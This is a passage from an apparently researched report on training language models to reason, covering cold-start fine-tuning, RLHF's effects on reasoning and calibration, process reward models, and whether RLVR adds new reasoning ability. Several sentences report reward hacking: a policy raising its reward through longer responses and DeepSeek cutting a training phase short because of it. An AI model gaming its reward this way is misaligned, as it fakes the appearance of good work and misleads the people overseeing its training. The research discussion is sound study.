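Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_\beta$ is the teacher, *T* is the length of the solution and γ is a discount of 0.999. If the last two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under the teacher but 0.3 and 0.2 under the student, the product is 1/3 × 1/4, so the token before them would get about a twelfth of its normal weight. Zhang and colleagues limit each token's ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35, so it takes around 30 implausible tokens in a row to reduce the weight to a twelfth.

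On the logic puzzles, PEAR followed by RL scored higher than ordinary SFT followed by RL at all four model sizes. The gain was largest for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 38.3 per cent instead of 13.1, and was 5 to 10 points for the others. On mathematics, three models gained 4 to 6 points on average. A fourth, which DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, gained 25, mainly because ordinary SFT had worked so badly that the model solved only 1 per cent of the 2024 AIME after RL. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token by its own ratio and ignored the rest of the solution, three of four models did worse than with ordinary SFT.

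Staying close to the model's own distribution isn't enough. The short examples that worked badly for Kang and colleagues' models were closer to what those models would have written anyway, and probably gave them less to learn. Zhang and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty during SFT kept the model closer to its starting point but could make the SFT and RL gradients less aligned. A good example seems to be one that the student couldn't yet produce but could finish once started. Students can also start RLVR poorly and end well. In Piskorz and colleagues' work, those with the highest final rewards started near zero.

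#### A low score that was mostly bad formatting

*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking reversal. Textbooks and forums contain far more short worked solutions than long chains of thought, and developers want to train on both. One approach is next-chunk reinforcement learning, in which the model reads part of a solution, reasons about what comes next, and earns a reward if it predicts the next token or sentence correctly. Its inventors had compared it with SFT on short solutions alone, and that kind of SFT ruins a model's habit of reasoning at length.

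Tang and colleagues added a simpler alternative, *mixed SFT*, which trains on short solutions and long chains together. They used a base model with 30 billion weights, 421,000 short solutions from a mathematics forum, and 152,000 long chains written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Every version then went through the same RLVR. The scores are averages over six sets of competition problems.

| Training before RLVR | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
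|---|---|---|
| SFT on long chains only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| SFT on short solutions, then on long chains | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| SFT on long chains, then next-token RL | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| SFT on long chains, then next-sentence RL | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| Mixed SFT | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Mixed SFT led to the highest score after RLVR, even though its score before RLVR was by far the lowest. It used less than a sixtieth of the GPU-hours that either form of next-chunk RL needed on the same short solutions. Adding next-chunk RL after mixed SFT did not improve the score.

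Tang and colleagues attribute the low score to formatting errors. After seeing two styles of solution, the model sometimes skipped its reasoning or put the answer in the wrong place. RLVR soon corrected this, and accuracy rose as the format improved. The test score before RLVR therefore did not reflect most of what the model had learned.

The failure of the two-stage version is harder to explain. Tang and colleagues argue that training on the long chains overwrote what the model had learned from the short solutions. As evidence, they tested both versions after RLVR on 100 problems from the short-solution set, and the mixed model scored 68.6 per cent to the two-stage model's 59.2. But the mixed model led by even more on the competition problems, so it may have been better at mathematics in general. Forgetting the short solutions also can't explain why the two-stage model ended up 7 points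 below a model that had never seen them. The experiment used one base model and one mixing ratio, and covered mostly mathematics.

### Designing a cold start in practice

A developer can check whether a model needs a cold start by sampling 16 or more responses to each training question and counting the questions that get both right and wrong answers. If there are many such questions, RL can probably start without a cold start, though one may still raise the final score or make the output easier to read, as it did for R1.

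There is no standard amount of data. Fang and colleagues used 3,912 examples for one narrow task, *Reasoning Curriculum* used 10,000 mathematics solutions from R1, and Zhang and colleagues used about 100,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. All three teams took solutions from stronger or more fully trained models and kept only those with correct answers. This filter is easy to apply but discards the hardest problems. It removed 61 per cent of Fang and colleagues' puzzles, and the results with wrong solutions suggest that some of the rejected material would have been useful. Kang and colleagues' results favour long examples or a range of lengths. For the model in *Each Prompt Matters*, Shopee drew prompts from several fields, including mathematics, code and online shopping, and removed duplicates, harmful text and anything that overlapped with its tests.

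Most of these teams made one to four passes over the data, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. These rates were 10 to 50 times the usual rate in the RL that followed, 0.000001. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a higher learning rate or extra passes could raise scores after SFT without raising them after RL. Yu, Guo and colleagues' survey describes several newer SFT methods designed to leave room for improvement during RL by preserving the relative probabilities of alternative tokens.

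Choosing between candidate models is the hardest part, because a short trial of RL can also mislead. The mixed-SFT model trailed all the others early in RLVR, and Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest early on often doesn't reach the highest final score. Measuring pass@64 and held-out loss takes less compute than a full RL run, but pass@64 would probably have undervalued the mixed-SFT model, since a response with its answer in the wrong place counts as a failure.

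By 2026 it had also become harder to say where a cold start begins. DeepSeek's was a brief stage with a few thousand examples. Tang and colleagues trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of them from ordinary worked solutions. That looks more like *mid-training*, the stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers train a model on selected text to extend its abilities. Other researchers have moved next-chunk RL into mid-training or even pretraining. A "base" model may therefore have seen a lot of worked reasoning before SFT, as R1-Zero's base model had. A successful RL run from such a model doesn't show that RL works without demonstrations.

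## Does RLHF raise reasoning performance?

RLHF rewards the responses that people prefer, so any change in a model's reasoning is usually a side effect. RLHF might teach the model to reason through problems it could never solve before. It might make existing reasoning easier to use, for instance by getting the model to finish its answers. Or it might weaken reasoning while improving qualities that people notice more readily.

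In principle, pass@*k* can distinguish these possibilities. Newly learned reasoning should raise pass@*k* even at large *k*. Easier access should raise pass@1 but leave pass@*k* roughly unchanged at large *k*, and a trade should lower pass@1. But most of the evidence is single test scores, which bear on the question only indirectly.

### The alignment tax

RLHF made people like GPT-3's responses much more, but it also lowered some of the model's test scores. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that plain PPO training made the model worse at reading comprehension, translation and common-sense questions. They called this loss an *alignment tax*. These are the scores of the models with 175 billion weights when each prompt included a few solved examples:

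| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with counting and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

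DROP is the benchmark closest to a test of reasoning, and scores on it fell by 7.5 points after PPO. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1. Most of the loss without examples had already appeared after SFT, so preference rewards can't have been its main cause.

The last column shows the remedy, which was to mix in eight pretraining examples for every response the model generated. This doubled the training time and recovered most of the lost performance, and labellers liked the responses about as much as before. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In a 1.3-billion-weight model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size did not restore the DROP and SQuAD scores, and it greatly reduced the reward the model earned. The penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, which may be why it did little for skills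 that those prompts rarely needed.

Part of the tax may also reflect the style of the answers rather than the model's ability. The tests cut off each response at the first line break and scored DROP responses by how closely their words matched a target answer. For one sample question, the target is "25 to 44". The response "people aged 25 to 44" is correct but would score about 75 out of 100, because two of its five words are not in the target. A model that has learned to answer in sentences can therefore lose points without reasoning any worse.

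### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a range of school, university and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

Scores on individual exams moved much more than the average:

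| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 |

Scores fell on two mathematics exams and rose on one, so there is no clear pattern for reasoning. The exams were also short. The GRE percentages are consistent with a 40-question test, where a gain of 10 percentage points is only four more correct answers.

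The comparison suggests that RLHF neither taught GPT-4 much reasoning nor greatly reduced its performance overall. It provides little evidence about whether RLHF made reasoning easier to use, because OpenAI gave both models the same help. Each prompt contained solved questions with written explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer. A user who simply types a question gives a base model no such guidance. OpenAI did not make the same comparison on free-response questions, because the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage.

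Post-training worsened GPT-4's *calibration*, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 70 per cent probability to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them will be correct. OpenAI found that the base model was well calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and that the post-trained model was much less so. OpenAI compared the model only before and after all of post-training, so RLHF may not be the only cause.

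The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how preference rewards could make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.7, and such answers are right 70 per cent of the time. If the reward model scores that answer one point above the alternatives and β is 1, training multiplies its odds by about 2.7. This raises its probability to 0.86, although such answers are still right only 70 per cent of the time.

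The model keeps some information about its own reliability. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), GPT-4 was substantially better calibrated when it stated its confidence in words than when researchers read its confidence from the token probabilities.

### Why people may prefer a wrong answer

A labeller may have to check every step of two long solutions to know which is right. Few labellers have the time or expertise to do this, so they rely partly on features they can see quickly, such as length, layout and a confident tone.

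Suppose labellers compare a short correct solution with a longer one that contains an error. They notice the error 40 per cent of the time and otherwise choose the longer solution. The wrong solution then wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score about 0.4 higher than the correct one. RLHF would make wrong solutions of that kind more likely, even though no labeller wanted a wrong answer.

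Instructions to labellers can have a similar effect. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to reward humility about uncertain facts. They suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

A reward model can add its own errors. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an NVIDIA report on reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion weights and used each one for RLHF on the same small reasoning model. With the smallest reward model, the reasoning model raised its reward partly by writing longer responses, and its score on Arena-Hard, the chat test, dropped substantially when the graders corrected for style. With the largest, response length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME was about 3 per cent higher than with the smallest. Small reward models seem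 to learn the superficial features of preferred responses more readily than the qualities that make those responses good.

### Human labels on individual steps

People can also judge the reasoning itself. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step of a solution, while *outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final answer. A model trained to score steps is called a *process reward model*.

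Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often the reasoning contained an error. Outcome feedback was enough for accurate final answers and needed fewer labels. Step labels, or a reward model that imitated them, helped to make the reasoning sound as well. The GPT-4 report lists a system from this work as the best earlier result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 87.3 per cent correct. That system used an outcome-based reward model, first as the reward in reinforcement learning and then to choose among finished answers.

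In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used human step labels on a larger scale. They had people check each step of a model's solutions and trained a *verifier*, a model that scores candidate solutions, to predict those judgements. A verifier trained only on final answers learns to approve faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, and step labels correct this. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), step labels improved performance by about 8 per cent over outcome labels but required considerable labour. The gain came from a better verifier, so the experiment does not show what effect the same labels would have had as a reward for training the policy.

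These two studies are the clearest cases of human feedback improving reasoning, but they had little in common with ordinary RLHF because the labellers judged whether steps were correct instead of choosing the response they preferred.

By 2025, checked answers had largely replaced human labels for reasoning steps, partly because of the labels' cost. Researchers had first tried to avoid that cost by generating the labels automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this development. Math-Shepherd, one of the automatic methods, estimates the quality of a step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point. If six of eight attempts reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. The method needs no human labels, but a wrong step that the model usually repairs would also get a high score.

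*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically failed on mathematics problems harder than those in GSM8K and the MATH competition set, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. Like other learned reward models, they are also open to reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training directly on their scores can raise the reward without improving the reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that process reward models bring back the weakness that RLVR had removed.

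R1-Zero then succeeded without step labels. A program can reliably check answers to contest mathematics problems, and Uesato and colleagues had recommended outcome feedback for such problems. These checks still miss faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer.

### Recent evidence that RLHF can help

*Tulu 3* compares models saved after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, and reports that each stage improved core skills. Its preference stage used DPO, so the comparison is evidence about preference tuning more than about RLHF itself.

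Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained three models from Qwen3 base models, two with 8 billion weights and one with 14 billion. One of the three, the "unified" model, can answer with or without written reasoning. After SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek's models, the team ran RLHF as the first stage of reinforcement learning and tested each model before and after that stage.

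| Test | 8B, reasoning only | 8B, unified | 14B, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 → 86.4 | 83.6 → 86.1 | 86.9 → 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 → 67.3 | 63.5 → 66.8 | 68.3 → 71.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.6 → 70.3 | 59.2 → 70.2 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.2 → 33.3 | 26.1 → 28.2 | 34.5 → 38.8 |
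| Arena-Hard | 71.7 → 89.9 | 70.0 → 90.1 | 76.9 → 93.1 |
| IF-Eval | 66.3 → 45.5 | 70.8 → 50.1 | 69.8 → 56.2 |

Every reasoning score rose, with large gains of 9 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench. Yet Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts because they did not expect the reward model to judge such answers reliably. In an early experiment that kept the mathematics prompts, accuracy on the 2025 AIME dropped by 2 per cent, so RLHF helped mathematics only when those prompts were left out.

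#### Shorter answers

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to less verbose and less repetitive reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, the unified model used far fewer tokens after RLHF and became more accurate at every level of difficulty. Length matters because a response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Small and medium-sized SFT models left 15 to 20 per cent of their AIME responses unfinished at a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

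Shorter reasoning can raise a score considerably even if the reasoning is no better, because more responses finish within the token limit. If a model finishes 85 per cent of its responses and 80 per cent of those are right, it scores 68 per cent. If it finishes 95 per cent with the same accuracy, it scores 76 per cent. The final tests allowed about 64,000 tokens, so fewer responses would have hit the limit, and this effect may not account for the whole gain.

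These results fit the view that RLHF makes a model's existing reasoning ability easier to use. The training prompts contained no contest problems, so the models probably did not learn many new methods for solving them.

It is less clear that human preferences caused the gain. During RLHF, Wang and colleagues limited responses to about 12,000 tokens. The reward model normally scored only the final answer, but when a model had not finished reasoning, it scored the entire unfinished text, usually low, which in effect penalised long reasoning. A plain length penalty might have produced much of the same gain, and a run with only that penalty would show how much the preferences added. In the comparison of reward models, using the largest instead of the smallest changed coding scores by less than 1 per cent, which suggests that the quality of the preference judgements mattered little for coding.

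#### The order of the stages

RLHF added more to the LiveCodeBench scores than the later stage of RLVR on programming, which added 2.8 to 4.7 points. In mathematics, RLVR added more than RLHF. On the 2025 AIME, the two smaller models gained 7.9 and 6.7 points from RLVR on mathematics, compared with 3.5 and 2.2 from RLHF. But RLHF came first, so some of its gains may be ones that any reinforcement learning would have produced. Wang and colleagues had earlier tried RLVR on mathematics and code before RLHF. They found it better to start with RLHF, because the mathematics stage then began with a stronger model and needed fewer steps.

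The clearest loss was in following exact instructions, where IF-Eval scores fell by 14 to 21 points. The reward model gave higher rewards to responses that people would like, even when those responses broke a rule about length or format. The next stage, RLVR on such rules, raised IF-Eval scores above their level before the drop. It also shortened the reasoning further and lowered one of the smaller models' scores on the 2025 AIME by 2.8 points, so shorter reasoning is not always better.

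#### The second Nemotron-Cascade model

NVIDIA moved RLHF later in the training order for its next model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. They ran RLHF after training on instructions, science questions and tool use, and after on-policy distillation. They put instruction training first because it can make responses less pleasing to people, which RLHF can then repair. They think the best order depends on how a particular model behaves.

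For distillation, Yang and colleagues used earlier versions of the model as teachers, choosing the version with the best validation results for each skill. For mathematics they chose the SFT model over a version that had gone through RLHF directly after SFT, so RLHF probably did not improve this model's mathematics. There may have been less to correct, since the model already scored about 90 per cent on the 2025 AIME when distillation began.

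Distillation also taught the model's chat style in fewer steps than RLHF did. From the same starting point, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on the hard prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF raised it to 80.7. On creative writing, the two methods scored almost the same, at 71.0 and 71.2. This comparison excludes the RLHF used to train one of the teachers.

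Both reports come from the same company, and other evidence suggests that RLHF plays a smaller role in reasoning. DeepSeek kept R1's preference phase short because of reward hacking. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert says the field has not accepted the recipe in the first *Nemotron-Cascade* report as state of the art. He describes a newer approach in which developers train specialist models in parallel, then combine their skills in one student through on-policy distillation. The finding that RLHF improves reasoning when it is the first RL stage therefore rests mainly on three related models, all of which began with unusually wordy SFT.

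### Rewarding reasoning that no program can check

Developers often use a language model to judge answers that no program can check, such as a proof in ordinary language or a legal argument. Two changes address the weaknesses of ordinary preference scores.

One approach is to use a *generative reward model*, which writes an assessment before it gives a verdict, whereas the usual kind returns only a number. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a generative process reward model that explains what is right or wrong with a step before labelling it. *PRO-Step* applies the idea to questions that require searching documents, where its reward model checks both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved text supports it.

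Yang and colleagues also used a generative reward model for RLHF. The *Nemotron-Cascade* report had suggested that such a model might prevent the loss in instruction following, and in the second version that loss was negligible. The base model, the data and the order of stages had also changed, so the reward model may not be the only reason.

A model that reasons well isn't necessarily a good judge. Wang and colleagues turned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a standard reward model, which gives each response a single score. In its reasoning mode, it scored 46.4 per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better response higher. With reasoning turned off, it scored 91.7 per cent, and an older Qwen model of the same size that did not reason scored 93.2 per cent. A model may need training to use its reasoning when it judges.

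The other change is to give the judge a rubric describing what to look for. To train GPT-4 for safety, OpenAI gave a GPT-4 classifier the prompt, the response and a written rubric, and had it sort the response into categories such as a refusal in the desired style or an evasive refusal. The category determined part of the reward. A rubric for reasoning could award points for particular steps, like an examiner's marking scheme. Yang and colleagues used one to grade their model's answer to a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though not to train the model. A language model compared the proof with a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the proof was too intricate for their human expert to check every step.

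When a program can check part of a task, developers can combine its verdict with a judge's score. In their instruction training for models that always reason, Wang and colleagues used

$$r=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(z) & \text{if the response obeys every rule}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *z* is the preference score relative to the other responses in the group, and σ keeps the second term between 0 and 1. A response that obeys the rules gets 1.73 if its preference score is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below. However pleasing it is, a response that breaks a rule gets nothing. The same design would work for mathematics, with a correct answer as the condition and a judgement of the reasoning as the second term.

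For proofs, *LeanPRM* reduces the dependence on labels generated by a language model. It takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary language. These labels are more reliable than a language model's and cheaper than an expert's. But the verifier is still a learned model, so reward hacking remains possible.

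## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teach new reasoning?

RLVR greatly raised R1-Zero's pass@1 on the AIME, but the model may only have learned to solve more often the problems it already solved occasionally. Comparing the base and trained models' pass@*k* at large *k* can test this. If the base model also solves a problem within a few hundred attempts, RLVR made the solution more frequent but did not have to create it.

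### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and for Llama-3.1-8B. They used six sets of mathematics problems, three of programming problems and two of mathematics problems with images, and drew up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

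To see how the gap develops, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. These are its scores on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
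| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps brought most of the gain in pass@1 and barely lowered pass@256. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The loss therefore seems to come more from long training on the same problems than from RLVR itself. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on these problems, three ended slightly above the base model's pass@256.

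Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 40 per cent of its attempts and the other in 2 per cent. Its pass@1 is 21 per cent. Its pass@256 is above 99 per cent, because even on the harder problem the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶). If training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90 per cent and lowers it on the harder one to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

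On the harder problem, 85 per cent of GRPO's groups of eight responses would contain no success, so GRPO does little to preserve the model's rare solution. Updates on other problems can then erase it.

Yue and colleagues also found that the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. For two AIME problems, the base model was about as likely to write the trained model's responses as its own more probable ones. They concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. By contrast, a Qwen model trained with SFT on R1's responses stayed well above its base model as *k* grew.

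### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's pass@256 can fall even when it learns to solve some new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable as training continued. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

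In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found the same imbalance when they compared several trained models with their base models. More questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely.

Some problems move from "unsolvable" to solvable by chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts, so a second round of sampling would solve some "unsolvable" problems without any training.

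Chen and colleagues explain the losses as *overtraining*. If one of eight responses to a problem is right, the estimated success rate is already high enough to make pass@256 almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the policy on fewer solutions. They tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight responses had failed, and pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the base model's.

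That result is weaker evidence of new reasoning than it may seem. GRPO would have ignored those groups, so Chen and colleagues gave every wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. These updates could only make wrong responses less likely. In the toy model from the start of this report, lowering the probability of B raises the probabilities of A and C. The training never reinforced a correct solution to these problems, so it more likely shifted probability to solutions the model could already write.

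They then used this idea to build *Bayesian boundary gating*, a method that gives the most weight to problems with no observed success. On three of four tests, the trained model's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's, and its pass@1 was 9 to 13 points higher. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7, but that ten-point gain is only three problems. The method seems to prevent most of the loss, but there is only weak evidence that it adds much to what the model can solve.

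### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that a base model's successes at large *k* may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. A base model can do better by narrowing the range, even without a sound solution.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a measure called *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a response as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer are right. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of R1 checked each chain of thought several times. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. The base model caught up when only final answers were checked, but on *CoT-Pass@K* the trained model stayed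 clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to *k* = 1,024. It had little advantage on two easier tests and none on Minerva.

They also offer a proof that rewarding only answers still favours correct reasoning, as long as correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. If 20 per cent of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains give the right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty ones 10 per cent, the average reward is 0.26. GRPO then gives sound chains an average advantage of about +1.46 and faulty ones −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. The proof doesn't show that any of this reasoning is new, because training can't reinforce sound chains that the model never produces.

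The results depend on the judge and on a single trained model. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so part of the gap may come from base models skipping steps in otherwise sound solutions. Yue and colleagues had checked the hardest solved problems by hand and found few pure guesses. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in school mathematics and for five of six on the AIME, though six problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

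Programming is a better test, because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is almost never a guess. Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up on code too, but *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that RL after a strong SFT stage still raised pass@128 by 5 per cent on a recent version of LiveCodeBench. It also found that the gain from RL on the 2025 AIME shrank from 8.3 per cent at *k* = 8 to 1.2 per cent at *k* = 128, as expected if guessing helps the weaker model. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' recovery in mathematics, but they can't explain the recovery in code that Yue and colleagues saw.

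### Longer training and less familiar tasks

Most of the runs that Yue and colleagues examined were short and covered one subject. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many responses the researchers sampled. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns but also reported some loss in pass@*k*.

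The *ProRL* model's gains did not extend to the hardest contest mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that common open models with up to 8 billion weights fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. The *ProRL* model also did poorly on them with the same number of attempts. Long training therefore seems to help most on tasks that are unfamiliar to the starting model but not too hard for it to begin solving.

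If a model never solves a problem, it can first learn from easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training problems from easier to harder to extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

### Does accuracy cost variety?

*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

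It is zero when the model always gives the same response. For the three-answer toy model it starts at 0.80.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in RL unless developers take steps to preserve it, and that scores level off as it runs out. They fitted a simple rule that links the score *R* to the entropy:

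$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ from case to case. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.7, the score is 16 per cent at an entropy of 1, 48 per cent at 0.1 and 50 per cent at zero. On this account, the model gains accuracy by losing variety, and its highest possible score is −*a* + *b*.

The mechanism is a covariance between a token's current probability and the change that training makes to its logit. When training mostly rewards tokens the model already favours, each update concentrates the model's probability further. Rewarding rare tokens has the opposite effect. According to *ENVS* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two other algorithms.

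But entropy can fall without the policy losing a correct solution. At the RLVR optimum with β = 0.1, the toy policy almost never produces the wrong answer and keeps both correct ones at 2:1, with an entropy of 0.64. If it then stops producing C, one of the correct answers, entropy falls to zero and accuracy hardly changes. Only the second fall removes a correct solution, but entropy alone does not distinguish the two.

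Entropy appears to explain only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. It still had lower pass@*k* than the base model at large *k*. In some of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, RLVR made individual tokens more varied but final answers less varied.

#### Remedies

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that restrain the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, an RL training library, the remedies beat GRPO by 2.0 per cent on average for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

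*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term to the advantage that favours tokens where the model is uncertain. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that PPO's two clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy, so developers can control it by setting the limits separately. *BroRL* (2025) samples many more responses per problem, which makes an update less likely to harm a solution that wasn't sampled. Consistent with this, Yue and colleagues found that 32 responses per problem gave a higher pass@128 than eight, although the trained model still scored below its base model. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001, the strength DeepSeek used for R1, lowered pass@128 considerably and left pass@1 about the same.

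*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) found no clear winner among the methods it compared. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy on five tests with a 3-billion-weight model, and KL-Cov had the best with a 7-billion-weight model. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-weight model still solved 71.0 per cent of MATH-500. The larger model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent on that test within 400 steps as its responses reached the length limit. Keeping entropy high is therefore not enough. Avoiding an entropy collapse may still be useful, because *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with less entropy were also worse calibrated.

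### When researchers control what the model has seen

People outside the companies that built Qwen and Llama don't know exactly what text the models were pretrained on, so they can't be sure which solutions are new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training text themselves. They trained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic story problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo. Each problem in pretraining needed between 2 and 10 operations. They counted a response as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

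They then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The gain reached 42 per cent. It disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard.

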